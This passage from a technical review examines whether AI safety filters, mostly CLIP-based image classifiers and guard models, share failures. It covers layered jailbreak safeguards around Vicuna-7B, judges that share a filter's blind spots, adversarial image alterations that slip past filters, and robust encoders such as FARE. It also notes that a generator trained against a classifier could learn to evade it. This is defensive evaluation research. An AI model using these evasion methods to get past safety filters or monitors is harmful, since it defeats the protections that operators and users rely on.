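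Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the mean correlation between these six judges. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how often weaker models got a pair wrong, which may be a poor guide to which pairs are hard for the strongest models. They don't identify the cause of the correlation. The evidence is also from text, where companies may share training data without sharing any model.

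### A measurement from text: layered safeguards

The most direct test of whether safety filters fail together also involves text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model that is relatively easy to prompt into giving harmful answers. The safeguards included a filter for improbable text, a guard model, and two linear probes that classify a request from Vicuna's internal state. For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search tried to find a wording that got past each safeguard, and an AI grader decided whether the reply was harmful. The researchers ran the whole search three times.

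The guard model stopped nearly everything, so its results barely varied and its correlations with the other six safeguards were close to zero. Correlations between pairs of those six ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This doesn't clearly show that they share weaknesses, because runs of the search with no safeguard had a mean correlation of 0.62 with each other. The highest correlation between two safeguards was only 0.026 above that mean, while the three estimates behind the mean differed by up to 0.094.

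Most of the correlation seems to come from the requests, because Vicuna answers some of them far more readily than others. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the mean correlation among the six safeguards fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards' errors are still not independent, but the results show no sign that any particular pair shares a special weakness. The grader probably added little to the correlation, since its labels correlated at 0.93 when it graded the same replies twice.

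These correlations also don't show that two safeguards fail on the same input, because the search wrote a different prompt for each safeguard. The researchers therefore ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. The text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts, so Vicuna responded as it would have without them. Without the results for the unprotected model, this would have looked like a serious shared weakness. A test of image filters also needs to check whether each filter blocks anything.

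The researchers then ran the safeguards together. Without the guard model, 57% of the harmful requests got past the remaining six, although only 47% had got past all six when each was tested alone. The strongest of the six let 65% through on its own, so the other five helped less than half as much as we would expect from the separate tests. All seven together refused 83% of harmless requests, although only 60% had been refused by at least one safeguard alone. Some of these safeguards change the prompt or the way Vicuna replies, and combining them caused refusals that no single safeguard had caused. Filters that only inspect a finished image don't change it, so they shouldn't interact in this way.

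The guard model let through 3% of the requests from one search method and 19% from another, although the second had a much smaller search budget. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, too few attacks succeeded for a useful comparison between pairs. These findings apply to deliberate attacks on two small language models, and ordinary errors on generated images could follow a different pattern.

### Which comparison would isolate the encoder

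Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected the language model to be a common cause of failure, since all seven safeguards protect it. They point out that testing this would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards the same. The equivalent test for image filters would change only the encoder.

To measure the effect of sharing an encoder, a researcher could train two heads on separate halves of one labelled collection, first with both heads on encoder A, then with one on A and the other on encoder B. Both pairs would use the same policy, test images and test labels. The researcher would also set the thresholds so that every filter misses the same share of unsafe images, say 10%, because both the ratio and the correlation depend on the miss rates. If the correlation were 0.60 with one encoder and 0.35 with two, sharing the encoder would account for 0.25. The remaining 0.35 would come from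 the difficulty of the images, the labels and whatever the two halves of the training collection have in common.

One such comparison wouldn't be enough. The researcher should also put both heads on encoder B, in case A is unusual, and repeat the test with other encoders and other splits of the data. Joint misses are rare, so chance has a large effect on their number. A fifth of UnsafeBench contains about 800 unsafe images, and two independent filters that each miss 10% of them would both miss only about eight.

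The choice of encoder B also matters. OpenAI's versions of CLIP share their training data, so two of them would also share any gap in that data. Testing an encoder that another organisation trained on different data would show how much an operator gains by replacing both the encoder and its training data.

Comparing existing products can't separate these effects. Q16 and NudeNet have different encoders, but they also differ in training images, labels and scope, any of which could explain why they miss different images. Controlled tests can also give unexpected results. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing CLIP didn't reliably increase the homogenization ratio.

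It is easier to measure how often filters fail together than to explain why they do. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a high ratio could be reason enough to require companies to disclose which components their systems share.

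## How an encoder's errors reach the filters built on it

If an encoder barely records the detail that makes a picture unsafe, the picture's embedding will be close to that of a similar, harmless picture without it. Every filter built on that encoder is then likely to give the two pictures the same verdict. Results so far on ordinary pictures, which nobody has altered to fool a filter, support this prediction only in part, because models with different encoders, or with no pre-trained encoder, also fail on the same pictures.

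*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024), a study of vision-language models in general, described how models that use CLIP could fail to distinguish two pictures when CLIP gave them nearly the same embedding. The language model then repeated CLIP's mistake in its answer. Later studies examined whether the same thing happens with safety verdicts.

### Pairs that differ only in the unsafe detail

In *SAFETYPAIRS*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) built 1,510 pairs of pictures, each with an unsafe picture and a copy without the offending detail. They started from unsafe web pictures in the dataset for LlavaGuard, a guard model, which includes a written policy for each picture and the reason the picture breaks it. GPT-4o turned the reason into a short editing instruction, and an image-editing model carried it out.

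GPT-4o then checked each edited picture by answering about five yes-or-no questions, some on what should have changed and some on what should have stayed the same. One edit failed because the editor had needlessly altered a flag. About 72% of the edits failed. The researchers looked at the rest themselves and rejected 23% of those.

They gave each picture, with the policy, to eight vision-language models and asked whether the picture was unsafe. For comparison, they ran the same test on a balanced set of LlavaGuard's own pictures. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published accuracy and recall, because half of the pictures in each set are safe.

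| Model | Accuracy, pairs | Recall, LlavaGuard set | Recall, pairs | False alarms, LlavaGuard set | False alarms, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.0% | 69.9% | 64.2% | 19% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 69.9% | 67.4% | 61.7% | 22% | 22% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 67.1% | 51.2% | 43.6% | 17% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 47.0% | 14% | 13% |
| InternVL3 8B | 64.3% | 46.8% | 37.1% | 11% | 9% |
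| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.2% | 44.5% | 37.0% | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 10% | 13% |
| InternVL3 14B | 57.9% | 31.6% | 20.9% | 7% | 5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Helbling and colleagues write that no model exceeded 76%, and the best in their published results reached 73.0%. They conclude that the pairs are harder than ordinary pictures, and accuracy on the pairs was about three percentage points lower on average.

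The table shows that the loss comes from recall, which dropped by 6 to 11 points for every model. The false-alarm rates barely changed, except for LLaVA's, which fell. The near-identical copies can't have made the unsafe pictures harder to classify, because the unsafe pictures are unedited LlavaGuard pictures and each model judged one picture at a time. The pairs must therefore contain a harder selection of unsafe pictures. That is plausible, because a picture entered the set only if a small edit could make it safe, which favours pictures with a single, isolated offending detail.

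The most common error was to label both pictures in a pair safe. LLaVA's recall and false-alarm rate imply that it did this on 47% to 56% of the pairs and got both pictures right on 34% to 44%. A filter would make this error if its encoder lost the detail that distinguishes the two pictures. A lenient model would make it too, but leniency can't be the whole explanation, because the pairs generally remained harder than the ordinary pictures when the researchers varied the threshold for four of the models.

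### Does the encoder cause these errors?

Helbling and colleagues tested the encoder directly by measuring the cosine similarity between the two pictures in each pair with the CLIP encoder that LLaVA 1.5 uses. As a baseline, they matched LlavaGuard's pictures with the most similar picture of the opposite label. Their edited pairs were closer together in CLIP's embedding than the baseline pairs. LLaVA also made more errors on pairs with higher similarity, as one would expect from Tong and colleagues' work.

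The encoder may not be the cause of that correlation. Two pictures that are close in CLIP's embedding probably differ in a small or subtle way, which would make them harder for a model with any encoder. LLaVA's overall result doesn't fit the encoder explanation well. Its accuracy was 67.3% on the ordinary pictures and 67.1% on the pairs, the smallest drop of the eight models, although the pairs were much closer together in its own encoder. LLaVA receives an embedding for each small square of the picture, so two pictures can be very similar overall and still differ clearly in the one square that matters.

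Na suggests that ResponseGuard does worse on pictures because its encoder is frozen, but the evidence has a similar gap because Na never changed the encoder. A better test would use two guards with different encoders, A and B, and sort the pairs by how close their members are in each encoder. The numbers below are invented and show the share of pairs that each guard misjudges.

| Pairs | Guard with encoder A | Guard with encoder B |
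|---|---|---|
| Close together in A only | 60% | 40% |
| Close together in B only | 40% | 60% |
| Close together in neither | 30% | 30% |

Here each guard does worst on the pairs that its own encoder places close together. The guard with encoder A misjudges 60% of the pairs that are close in A, while the other guard misjudges 40% of them. The encoder explains this 20-point gap. If both guards misjudged 50% of those pairs, closeness in A would only be a sign that a pair is hard.

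The same test would show how much two separately trained encoders, A and B, resemble each other. If nearly every pair that is close together in A is also close together in B, an operator gains little by replacing one with the other.

### Errors that come after the encoder

GPT-4o's results suggest that many errors arise after the encoding step. GPT-4o checked the edits, and the researchers agreed with it on 77% of those it passed, so it could often tell whether a specific detail was still in a picture. Yet it missed 61% of the unsafe originals when asked whether the picture broke the policy. Helbling and colleagues kept the checking questions concrete because they considered the abstract question of safety to be the models' weak point. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found on *FVH-Bench* that more specific questions raised a model's recall by about 31 points without any change to its encoder.

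This evidence is indirect. GPT-4o answered the checking questions only about edited pictures. The right answer was often that something was absent, and a model that overlooked the detail would give the same answer. However, GPT-4o rejected most edits, so it did not always report success.

Another experiment in the study shows that a head's training matters too. The researchers trained linear probes, with only 2 to 32 examples per class for each probe, on four frozen encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, InternViT and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions. Adding the edited safe copies to the training pictures improved the probes' results on LlavaGuard pictures they had not trained on.

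This is probably because a probe trained on few examples learns whatever happens to separate them. If most of the unsafe examples show a weapon on a street at night, the probe may learn to flag dark streets. Adding a safe copy of the same picture, without the weapon, corrects this. The encoders had therefore recorded more of the relevant detail than the probes used at first, and some errors that seem to come from an encoder actually come from the head. But the researchers tested these probes on ordinary LlavaGuard pictures, so the result doesn't show whether a probe could tell apart the two pictures in a pair.

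### When models without a shared encoder failed together more

The studies above tested whether one model inherits its encoder's errors. Bommasani and colleagues tested whether two models that share CLIP fail on the same pictures. Using photographs of celebrities' faces, they trained one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. They built each pair of models in three ways and expected the pairs that shared more of CLIP to fail together more often.

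| How they built the two models | What the models share | Expected rank for joint failure | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on frozen CLIP | The whole encoder and the face pictures | Highest | Middle |
| Separately fine-tuned copies of CLIP | The starting weights and the face pictures | Middle | Lowest |
| Same design as CLIP, trained from scratch | The face pictures | Lowest | Highest |

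The researchers trained every version five times from different random starting points, using CLIP ViT-B/16 as the encoder, as in the original Q16 study. They measured the homogenization ratio.

The linear probes failed together more than the fine-tuned copies, as the researchers had expected. Fine-tuning lets each model change the encoder to suit its own task, so the two models' embeddings can become different, whereas two linear probes always receive the same embedding. But the models trained from scratch failed together most, even though they shared no pre-trained weights.

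Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that this is a more complicated effect of shared data. The from-scratch models were trained only on the celebrity pictures and may have learned patterns peculiar to that collection. For example, if most of the women wearing jewellery in those pictures have their hair tied back, one model may learn that tied-back hair is a sign of earrings, and another that it is a sign of a necklace. Both models would then be wrong about a woman with loose hair who is wearing earrings and a necklace. CLIP had already learned from 400 million varied pictures and captions, so the models built on it were less likely to depend on such patterns.

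If that explanation is right, sharing a narrow training collection can cause more joint failures than sharing a broad encoder. Two companies that each train a small nudity detector from scratch on the same public pictures could then share more errors than two companies that put separate heads on CLIP. The researchers didn't test their explanation, for example by training the two models from scratch on different sets of faces.

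The experiment's two models detect different things in the same picture, as the separate heads of MultiHeaded do. Two safety filters that both detect nudity can share label errors and hard cases that an earring model and a necklace model would not. The size of the effect therefore can't carry over to safety filters, and even the order of the three methods might change.

Sharing an encoder does little harm on tasks that the encoder makes easy. Bommasani and colleagues originally included eyeglasses and neckties, but the models rarely made errors on those tasks, and no face got a wrong answer on all four tasks. They dropped both so that there would be some joint failures to measure.

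A parallel experiment on text used RoBERTa, a language model, for four unrelated classification tasks. This time linear probes had the highest ratio, but the experiment didn't include models trained from scratch. BitFit, a method that leaves 99.92% of the model's weights unchanged, produced about as much joint failure as full fine-tuning, which changes all of them. The researchers conclude that the number of shared weights is probably the wrong way to measure sharing. Because the four tasks used different texts, the experiment could only test whether the models failed the same groups, defined by the gender of the people mentioned, not whether they failed on the same texts.

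### Average errors that rise and fall together

Li and colleagues report a result that can look like stronger evidence of inherited errors. They took eight pre-trained image networks, added a small trainable layer to each, and trained that layer separately on four image collections: everyday objects, satellite photographs, handwritten digits and items of clothing. Average error rates varied between the networks in a similar way on all four collections. For instance, VGG16 and VGG19 had lower error rates than ResNet50 and ResNet101 on every collection. The researchers warn that a defect in a pre-trained model could therefore cause failures across many uses.

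The result shows that the choice of encoder affects the quality of everything built on it. It doesn't show that two models built on one encoder fail on the same picture, because the four collections have no pictures in common. Suppose two filters on a weak encoder each miss 20% of unsafe pictures, and two on a strong encoder each miss 10%. Both filters' error rates are higher on the weak encoder, but the two filters in each pair could miss all the same pictures, some of the same, or none. The correlations were also calculated from only eight networks.

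In the same experiment with text models, error rates on two collections of financial text and one of emotional messages moved together, but error rates on news articles followed a different pattern. An encoder that does well on one kind of task may not do well on another, so a developer can't infer from the encoder's results on nudity how it will do on hate.

### Misses that different encoders have in common

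Classifiers with different encoders share some failures. When Qu and colleagues redrew unsafe photographs as paintings or arranged them in grids, Q16, LAION's detector and NudeNet all generally became less accurate. NudeNet, unlike the other two, doesn't use CLIP, but all three learned from photographs, which is a simpler explanation for the shared weakness than the encoder.

The only joint misses Qu and colleagues report are 58 hateful pictures that both Q16 and GPT-4V missed. That figure is too doubtful to use because it conflicts with the study's own miss rates, which imply that GPT-4V missed about 23 of the benchmark's hateful pictures and Q16 about 49. The two could share at most about 23 misses, and would share about seven if their errors were independent.

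The published examples show that joint misses happen, but not how often, or whether they happen more often than expected by chance. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4V's encoder, so even a reliable count of this pair's joint misses wouldn't show the effect of sharing an encoder.

Products from different companies also have similar weak areas. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested systems that edit pictures people upload. In the sexual category, OpenAI's system accepted 60.4% of the safe pictures and 14.8% of the unsafe ones, while Google's Gemini accepted 65.2% and 24.4%. For hate, OpenAI's system accepted 65.9% of the safe pictures and 68.1% of the unsafe ones, so hateful content had no visible effect on its decisions. Across the systems, the acceptance rate for safe pictures was about the same as for unsafe ones, or lower, in categories such as hate and illegal activity.

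The study attributes this to the age of the technology, since companies have used classifiers for sexual content for over a decade. Whether an image is hateful also depends more on context. If this explanation is right, these systems fail together on hate because none of them has a good check for it, whatever encoders they use. The study also found that different systems often treated the same content differently, which it takes as a sign that the companies have no common standard. But these results are for whole products, including any refusals by the editing model itself, so they can't isolate the image filters.

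### A comparison that existing classifiers allow

Qu and colleagues ran all their classifiers on the same pictures, so their data could show whether filters with the same encoder miss the same pictures. But apart from the doubtful count of 58, they published only separate scores for each classifier, which can't show this overlap. Helbling and colleagues did the same for their eight models.

The sexual category would be the best place to test whether classifiers that use CLIP tend to miss the same pictures. It has 683 unsafe pictures, 352 real and 331 generated. Four conventional classifiers cover it. MultiHeaded, Stable Diffusion's checker and LAION's detector use CLIP, and NudeNet doesn't. Of the six possible pairs, three share CLIP and three combine a CLIP-based classifier with NudeNet. A researcher could set each classifier's threshold so that it misses the same share of the 683 pictures,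 say 20%, and then count how many pictures both classifiers in each pair miss.

If each filter missed 20% of the 683 pictures and their errors were independent, each pair would share about 27 misses (0.2 × 0.2 × 683). Suppose the CLIP pairs shared 80 on average and the pairs with NudeNet shared 45. The average correlation between misses would then be about 0.48 for the CLIP pairs and 0.16 for the others. With 683 pictures, chance would rarely move a correlation by more than about 0.08, so the difference between the two groups would probably be real.

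An operator could conclude from the gap that adding NudeNet to a CLIP-based filter protects users better than adding another CLIP-based filter of equal quality. Proving that the encoder is the reason would still take the controlled experiment with two heads and two encoders. But the comparison needs no new pictures or training, and it would measure the overlap that operators face in practice. The researcher should also report results for real and generated pictures separately, since MultiHeaded was trained on generated pictures and the other three weren't.

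### The same classifiers at several stages

Filters can also share errors with the tools that prepare a generator's training data and those researchers use to judge its safety. The introduction and appendix of Qu and colleagues' study show how often the same few classifiers are used for all three tasks.

| Stage | Classifier | Who uses it and why |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Q16 and LAION's detector | LAION reports unsafe pictures in its collections |
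| Training data | MultiHeaded | Researchers estimate the share of unsafe pictures in four large public collections |
| Generated pictures | Stable Diffusion's checker | The generator withholds pictures before the user gets them |
| Research | Q16, often with NudeNet | Researchers count the unsafe pictures a generator makes, or test its safety measures |

All of these except NudeNet use CLIP. Researchers often use these classifiers. Qu and colleagues cite five studies that used Q16 to find unsafe pictures from text-to-image models and three that used it to test such models' built-in safety measures. One of the five is *Safe Latent Diffusion*, whose lead author also developed Q16.

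Using one classifier repeatedly can concentrate its errors. Suppose a training collection has 10,000 unsafe pictures, 8,000 with obvious unsafe content and 2,000 with subtle unsafe content. A CLIP-based classifier misses 2.5% of the obvious ones and 40% of the subtle ones. If the developer removes everything the classifier flags, 200 obvious pictures and 800 subtle ones remain. The classifier has caught 90% of the unsafe pictures, but 80% of those left are the kind it misses most often.

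A generator trained on the cleaned collection may then produce unsafe pictures in roughly the same mix. A filter with the same strengths and weaknesses as the one used for cleaning would miss 32.5% of them (0.2 × 2.5% + 0.8 × 40%), up from 10% before the cleaning. A filter that struggled with different pictures might still miss only about 10%.

Cleaning the data still helps in this example. If the generator then made a tenth as many unsafe pictures, the number that got past the filter would fall by about two-thirds. But it would still be more than three times the number expected if the two steps failed independently.

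Removing unsafe training pictures may also help least with the kinds of content that filters handle worst. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that the amount of unsafe material in the training data strongly affected a generator's output in categories that depend on what something looks like, such as nudity or wounds. For categories that depend on interpreting a scene, such as hate and humiliation, the study suggests that the part of the generator that encodes the prompt may matter more than the training pictures. If so, a developer who removes hateful training pictures would still need an output filter that recognises hate, the category where classifiers have done worst.

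### When the judge shares the filter's errors

Researchers who test a filter usually generate thousands of pictures, too many to label by hand, so they use another classifier to label them. They count the pictures it labels unsafe with and without the filter, and report the difference as the filter's benefit. This works only if that classifier can detect the unsafe pictures that the filter missed.

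Suppose a generator makes 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them unsafe, and the filter misses 100 of the unsafe ones. The judge also misses 10% of unsafe pictures and, for simplicity, raises no false alarms, so without the filter it counts 900 unsafe pictures. The table uses the numbers of joint misses from the example in the previous section.

| Correlation between the filter's and the judge's misses | Unsafe pictures that get past the filter | Of those, found by the judge | Reported reduction |
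|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 36 | 96% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The true reduction is 90% in every row. With a correlation of 0.6, the judge finds only 36 of the 100 pictures that got through, and the filter appears to let through less than half as many unsafe pictures as it really does. If the judge and the filter are the same classifier, the filter looks perfect. In general:

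unsafe pictures found ÷ unsafe pictures shown = 1 − (joint miss rate ÷ filter's miss rate)

This doesn't show up in the judge's own recall, which is 90% in every row. A researcher who tested the judge on a standard benchmark would find it accurate, but after the filter has run, the judge receives only the pictures that the filter missed.

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the filter and the judge each flag 2% of safe pictures independently, the judge counts 180 safe pictures as unsafe without the filter and about 176 with it. The total number of pictures it counts as unsafe then falls 75%, from 1,080 to 266, which understates the filter's benefit. An inaccurate judge can therefore make a filter look less effective than it is even when their errors are unrelated, while a judge that shares the filter's errors can make it look more effective.

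The usual research judges are not very accurate. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 of 0.665 for Q16 and NudeNet together on the categories the two cover, counting an image as unsafe if either classifier flagged it. Leng and colleagues compared three candidate judges with human labels before choosing one, and the best judge's accuracy was about 30 percentage points higher than the worst's. Such a comparison at least shows a judge's overall errors.

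Some research findings don't depend much on which classifier is used. *No Safe Dose* used four safety classifiers, with different designs, training data and policies, to judge all of its generated pictures. The rates of unsafe pictures differed about twofold between the classifiers, but all four showed the same pattern across the seven training conditions. If one generator makes twice as many unsafe pictures as another, a classifier that catches 80% of them and one that catches 40% will both show the twofold difference.

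That holds only while each judge catches about the same share of unsafe pictures in every condition. A filter changes that share if the judge has similar weaknesses, because it removes the pictures that both can detect and leaves those that both miss. Agreement among several judges doesn't help if they all share the filter's encoder. The same problem can arise in safety training that uses a classifier's verdicts as its target. A generator trained to avoid pictures that Q16 flags could learn to make unsafe pictures that Q16 doesn't flag, and a later test with Q16 would show this as an improvement.

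The most reliable check is for people to label a random sample of the pictures that the filter let through. In the example, the filter lets through 8,920 pictures, and 100 of them (1.1%) are unsafe. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 11 unsafe pictures, though it could easily contain 5 or 18 by chance. This estimate is imprecise, but its errors don't depend on the filter's encoder. The same people could also label the pictures that the judge flagged, which would show how many of those flags are false alarms.

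## Deliberately altered images

Some people alter pictures in ways too slight for a person to notice but enough to make a filter misclassify them. The threat is greatest where people upload pictures, as they do to image-editing tools, social platforms and collections of training data. Users of a hosted generator normally can't alter a picture before the output filter checks it, and anyone running an openly released generator can switch the filter off.

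To measure the threat, researchers specify what the attacker knows about the filter, which can be nothing, only its public encoder, or all its weights. They also limit how visible the alteration can be, usually by capping how much any colour value in the image can change.

### Robust accuracy in UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues tested classifiers against an attacker who knows every weight and can change each colour value by at most 1% of its range. For each classifier, they took 500 pictures that it had classified correctly and altered each one in four ways. One was random noise, and the other three were standard tests from security research, which search for a change that reverses the verdict. Robust accuracy is the share of these pictures that the classifier still gets right. It excludes pictures that the classifier originally got wrong, so a classifier that is right on 80% of pictures and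 has a robust accuracy of 0.90 is right on only 72% after the alteration.

NudeNet, the only one of the classifiers trained from scratch, had the lowest robust accuracy averaged over the four tests, at 0.30 on real pictures and 0.29 on generated ones. The four CLIP-based classifiers scored 0.36 to 0.51, and the general-purpose vision-language models LLaVA and InstructBLIP scored 0.56 to 0.73. PerspectiveVision, the version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues trained on UnsafeBench, scored 0.95 on the benchmark's test pictures and 0.91 on a separate collection of generated ones.

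The averages overstate the classifiers' robustness because random noise almost never changed a classification. CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder takes in about 150,000 colour values per picture, and random changes to that many values largely cancel out. Noise counts for a quarter of the average, so a classifier that failed the other three tests on every picture would still score 0.25. NudeNet scored only slightly higher, at 0.29. The table shows the results on generated pictures without the noise test. PerspectiveVision's row is for the separate collection.

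| Classifier | Reported average | Average without random noise | Lowest single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Q16 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LAION's detector | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

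A determined attacker would use whichever alteration works best, so the last column matters most to a defender. The figures in that column are upper limits on the share of pictures that survive all three deliberate tests, because a picture that survives one test may fail another. Based on the published figures, that share is between 0% and 47% for LLaVA and between 68% and 88% for PerspectiveVision.

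Six of the seven classifiers in the original comparison were easier to fool with generated pictures than with real ones, by up to ten percentage points. Qu and colleagues found that the classifiers were generally less confident about generated pictures, so a smaller change was enough to alter the classification. The tests need access to a model's weights, so they could not include GPT-4V, and its robustness is unknown.

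### Do pre-trained encoders make filters robust?

Qu and colleagues conclude that a classifier built on a large pre-trained model resists alteration better than one trained from scratch. Their strongest test doesn't support this for the conventional classifiers, because all five fell to about zero on both real and generated pictures. The four that use CLIP did better only in the weaker tests. The fifth, NudeNet, is the only one trained from scratch, and a single classifier is weak evidence for a general claim. It also differs from the other four in its design and training pictures.

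Other studies also suggest that ordinary pre-training offers little protection. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), CLIP's average accuracy at classifying images fell from 61.5% to 2.7% under a change less than half as large as UnsafeBench allowed. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP encoders with the same design but different training data. More data without quality control brought little benefit.

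The vision-language models did better in UnsafeBench, but their advantage may partly come from the tests. Researchers designed these for classifiers with a fixed set of labels, and Qu and colleagues had to adapt them to models that answer in sentences. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a somewhat larger change to the images cut LLaVA-1.5's captioning score from 100.3 to 9.6. A caption requires more detail than a safety verdict, so the two results don't contradict each other, but LLaVA's 0.67 in UnsafeBench isn't evidence that its image encoder is robust.

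### How far to trust PerspectiveVision's score

PerspectiveVision's training images had not been altered to fool a classifier. Qu and colleagues credit its greater robustness to the variety of generated images in its training data. They ran the same four tests on it, at the same settings, as on the other classifiers. It withstood standard tests that defeat the others, but the results don't show how it would fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

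One reason for doubt is that the standard tests use small changes in a model's score to guide how they alter an image. The guard model GuardReasoner-VL gives scores that are almost all very close to 0 or 1. If PerspectiveVision's training had a similar effect, the tests could fail to fool it even though another method would succeed. Nobody has published a test of this explanation.

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied eight purifiers, which are programs that clean a picture before a classifier receives it. On average, the classifier was wrong on 16% of pictures when the test ignored the purifier and 79% when the test took it into account. These classifiers sorted everyday objects, but the operator of a safety filter with an untested defence could also overestimate how well it works.

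A developer can check for this problem. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, confirmed that large enough changes to images defeated their models completely, since a test that can't defeat a model even then is probably broken. They also found that longer tests made little difference and that a test without access to the models' weights was no better at defeating them. An operator choosing a guard model could ask its developer for the results of the same three checks.

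### What a public encoder gives away

Keeping a filter's head secret gave it only limited protection in a test by Croce and colleagues. They used LAION's detector, which puts a small head on the public CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. The detector caught 99.6% of unaltered pornographic pictures. With changes about three times as large as in UnsafeBench, it caught 28.2% when the changes were made using only the public encoder, and none when they were made using all the weights.

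LAION has used this detector, along with lists of known abuse images, to clean its public collection. The detector removed 176 million images, about 3% of the total. Croce and colleagues warn that someone could use altered pictures to get sexual images into a future version of the collection.

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a more general form of this threat, in which a picture altered with knowledge of only the encoder can mislead classifiers built on it for many different tasks, even after their developers have trained them further. Safety heads that share an encoder inherit errors from it, and an attacker can cause such errors deliberately, because an alteration that moves a picture's embedding moves it for every head. The heads may still give different verdicts, and Croce and colleagues tested only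 one, so their result doesn't show how many of the same pictures would also get past Q16 or the Stable Diffusion checker.

### When altered pictures fool other filters

Transfer means that a picture altered to fool one model also fools another. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found that altered pictures fooled one guard model 76% to 86% of the time, but fooled guards with other encoders only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. However, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, report that pictures altered to fool a group of public CLIP models also affected closed commercial systems, including two services that detect sexual images.

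Both results can hold because transfer depends on which weakness an alteration exploits. A picture that fools one guard may exploit a peculiarity of that guard's encoder, while one that fools several CLIP models at once is more likely to exploit something they have in common. Commercial systems may share that weakness if they use a version of CLIP or a similarly trained encoder, though their developers rarely disclose whether they do.

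The studies also had different aims. Shi and colleagues caused false alarms on safe pictures, and they preferred alterations that affected a single guard. Their low transfer rates therefore don't show how often alterations would transfer if someone designed them to. They attribute the low rates to the guards' different encoders, but the guards also differ in their language models and safety training, so the comparison can't show that the encoders are the cause. An operator can't assume that a second filter from another company will stop a picture altered to get past the first.

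### Encoders trained to resist alteration

A robustly trained encoder has learned from altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. One method, called FARE, starts from an existing encoder φ₀ and trains a copy φ. For each training picture x, it reduces

loss = the largest value, over all allowed changes δ, of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between two embeddings. Training therefore keeps the new encoder's embedding of an altered picture close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered picture, even for the worst alteration.

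In the two-number example from the first section, the picture of a street fight had the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a similarity of 0.96 to "graphic violence", so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 blocked it. Suppose an alteration moves the embedding to (1, 0) in the ordinary encoder. The similarity drops to 0.60 and the picture passes. If the same alteration moves the embedding only to (0.90, 0.44) in the robust encoder, the similarity is 0.89 and the filter still blocks the picture. The loss, which is the squared distance between the original and altered embeddings, is 0.40 in the ordinary encoder and about 0.04 in the robust one.

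Because FARE preserves the original embeddings, a developer can replace CLIP with the robust version and keep the same text encoder. Another method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered pictures to the right category name. It distorts the original embeddings more, and in Croce and colleagues' test it recognised fewer ordinary pornographic pictures than FARE did.

Croce and colleagues' detectors have no trained classification head. Each detector compares a picture with a set of labelled pictures and gives it the label of the most similar one. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each detector classified correctly. The percentages are out of all pictures, including those the detector got wrong before they were altered.

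| Detector | Safe, ordinary | Unsafe, ordinary | Safe, altered | Unsafe, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |

The robust encoder caught 82.8% of the altered unsafe pictures, against 4.2% for the ordinary encoder, although the changes were twice as large as those in its training. Its recall on unaltered pictures was only one percentage point lower. If more than about 1.3% of the unsafe pictures that reach a filter were altered this strongly, the robust encoder would catch more unsafe pictures overall. However, it also wrongly flagged 7.8% of unaltered safe pictures, up from 4.6%, which could outweigh the gain on a service where nearly all pictures are safe. The test covered only pornography, so it provides little evidence about hateful or violent pictures.

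The effect of robust training on accuracy varies with the task. Croce and colleagues found that it made CLIP better at judging which of two pictures people would find more similar to a third. In most other work, it lowers accuracy. *Diversifying Counterattacks* compares how well several defences sort pictures into categories when the pictures are altered by one brightness level in 255.

| Encoder or defence | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, altered pictures |
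|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| FARE | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| TeCoA | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT, another robust training method | 42.3% | 28.8% |
| The study's own defence | 59.6% | 46.0% |

The defence in the last row leaves CLIP's weights alone and slightly changes each incoming picture to counteract any earlier alteration. It looks best on both measures, but the figures come from a short standard test. The purifiers that Wang and colleagues studied also looked strong until they were tested with alterations designed to get past them.

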